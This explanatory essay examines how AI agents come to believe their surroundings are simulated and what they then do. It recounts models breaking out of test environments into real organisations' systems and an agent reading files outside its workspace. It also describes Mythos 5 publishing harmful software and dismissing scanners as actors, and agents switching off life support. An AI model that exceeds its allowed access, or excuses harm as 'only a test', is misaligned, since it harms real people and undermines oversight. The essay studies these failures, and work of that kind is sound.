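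The stopped clock is an artefact in the strict sense, and many simulated worlds have one. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* notes that benchmarks often pause the world while the agent thinks, so that the score doesn't depend on the computer's speed. An agent that can read a clock can detect the pause by checking the time before and after thinking. Habdank removed this clue by moving the clock forward slightly at each action.

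One agent identified the simulator, the open-source program BioSim, from its sensor labels, much as one might recognise POV-Ray from a row of exactly five reflections. Another agent read files outside its workspace and found part of the scenario labelled as test material. Of all these cases, this second one is closest to the mirror proposer's other suggestion, that an AI could experiment with its own hardware.

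After Habdank corrected the faults, the agents stopped calling the base a simulation in their written reports, but "simulation" or a related word still appeared in their reasoning. The table gives the share of runs in which this happened during the first six shifts. Neither the instructions nor the readings contained any of these words.

| Model | Runs with recorded reasoning | Runs that used such a word |
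|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 140 | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69 | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74 | 34% |
| Grok 4.7 | 72 | 75% |

In 52 of the 54 Grok 4.7 runs that used a word like "simulation", it first appeared on the first shift, when the agent was looking over the plant. The count is crude, as Habdank says, because an engineer in a real control room might also use the word "simulation". *Trilemma* (2026) studies how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. It tries to be more exact by separating agents that suspect an evaluation from agents that merely treat their world as constructed, for example because "Time advances very slowly between calls". It also leaves out sentences where "the scenario" means the situation at hand.

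The two suspicions can lead to different conduct, because expecting an examiner gives a model a reason to behave well, while thinking the people around it don't exist takes one away.

### The real internet mistaken for a simulation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Each model was looking for a secret hidden on a fictional target's computer. It had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

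(An incident at the UK AI Security Institute is a different matter. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the testers there had deliberately given the model internet access.)

The model that tested its surroundings was an unreleased research model. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it the model reached the public internet. Anthropic reports in a later, longer assessment that the model spent about 50,000 tokens, or word fragments, on whether this internet was real. It checked a website's certificate, the digital credential that proves the site's identity, and found that it exactly matched the genuine one. But a well-known public file store was missing, and one request came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered far too fast for a real connection through an intermediate computer. It concluded that it was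 inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

The timing argument resembles the test with a flash of light between mirrors, and physics gives it little support. Light in glass fibre covers about 31,000 kilometres in 0.155 seconds, so the server could have been 3,000 kilometres away even if the exchange took five round trips. The argument was based on a rough idea of how slow such connections usually are, which the model weighted more heavily than the certificate.

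Anthropic replayed the episode to find out whether this was bad luck, and the model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75 percent of the replays. Anthropic also showed the pieces of evidence one by one to a fresh copy of the model, without the preceding events. The copy read 66 percent of them as signs of the real internet, compared with 31 percent for the original.

Claude Mythos 5 erred further in the same direction. It planned to publish harmful software in a public registry, and noted in its reasoning that this would be a real attack on the real internet. According to Anthropic's July account, it then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the certificates and because the computers gave the year as 2026.

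Both grounds come from out-of-date knowledge. A model's training text ends some time before anybody uses the model, so a date later than any in that text is to be expected in the real world. The proposer of the mirror test required "unfalsified" knowledge, and no one had falsified this model's knowledge, though it was out of date.

Mythos 5 continued for more than 1,800 actions. In its reasoning, it clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet for 1 percent of those actions, called its surroundings simulated for 72 percent, and did not address the question for the rest. Fresh copies shown the same evidence piece by piece judged 79 percent of it real. When security scanners installed the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

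Part of the gap between the original models and the fresh copies is reasonable. The originals had instructions that described a simulation, and by Bayes' rule a high starting probability can outweigh a lot of evidence. In July Anthropic leaned towards this explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It has since concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue their tasks.

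Several experiments support the later view. Anthropic interrupted replays of the Mythos 5 run to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It often answered yes around the time it committed to its plan, but hardly ever by the time it published the software, even though the evidence that the systems were real had grown stronger. At one decisive point, adding signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, yet it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the model's internal activity, but considers the results inconclusive.

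An AI's behaviour can vary even when it correctly works out that the world is real. The research model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, the third model, recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, an early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated.

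These incidents count against the confident claim in *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI would easily recognise reality by its size and detail. The models had reached a network that no test designer could have copied in full, yet two of them decided it was a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about a much more capable AI, and one that had not been wrongly told that the real world was a simulation. But the research model examined the evidence they had in mind and explained it by supposing a more powerful operator, which an AI of any intelligence could do.

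Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model accepted that the network was real but decided that the people on it were bots or actors. The result is hard to interpret because this time the situation really was fake. Other language models had written the messages from supposed humans, and a model that noticed this had good reason to think nobody would get hurt.

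Training may have contributed to this bias. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while it did something reckless, dishonest or destructive. These episodes were concentrated in tasks on simulated computer screens, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, the model said that its world was not real and used this as an excuse. Anthropic did not find a definite cause for the bias, which did not become more common during training.

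The effect on behaviour is the reverse of what Apollo Research and OpenAI saw in 2025, when models that suspected a test behaved better. The results from Habdank's lunar base fit neither pattern. When messages urged the agents to switch off life support, Grok 4.7 agents did so in all six runs where the instructions had presented the sender as trusted, and in none of the six where the instructions had presented the sender as another agent. In five of the six runs in each group, the agents had already called the base a simulation. The Russian-doll scheme relies on an AI being careful because it is unsure whether its world is real, but the same doubt can also lead an AI to treat harmful actions as acceptable.
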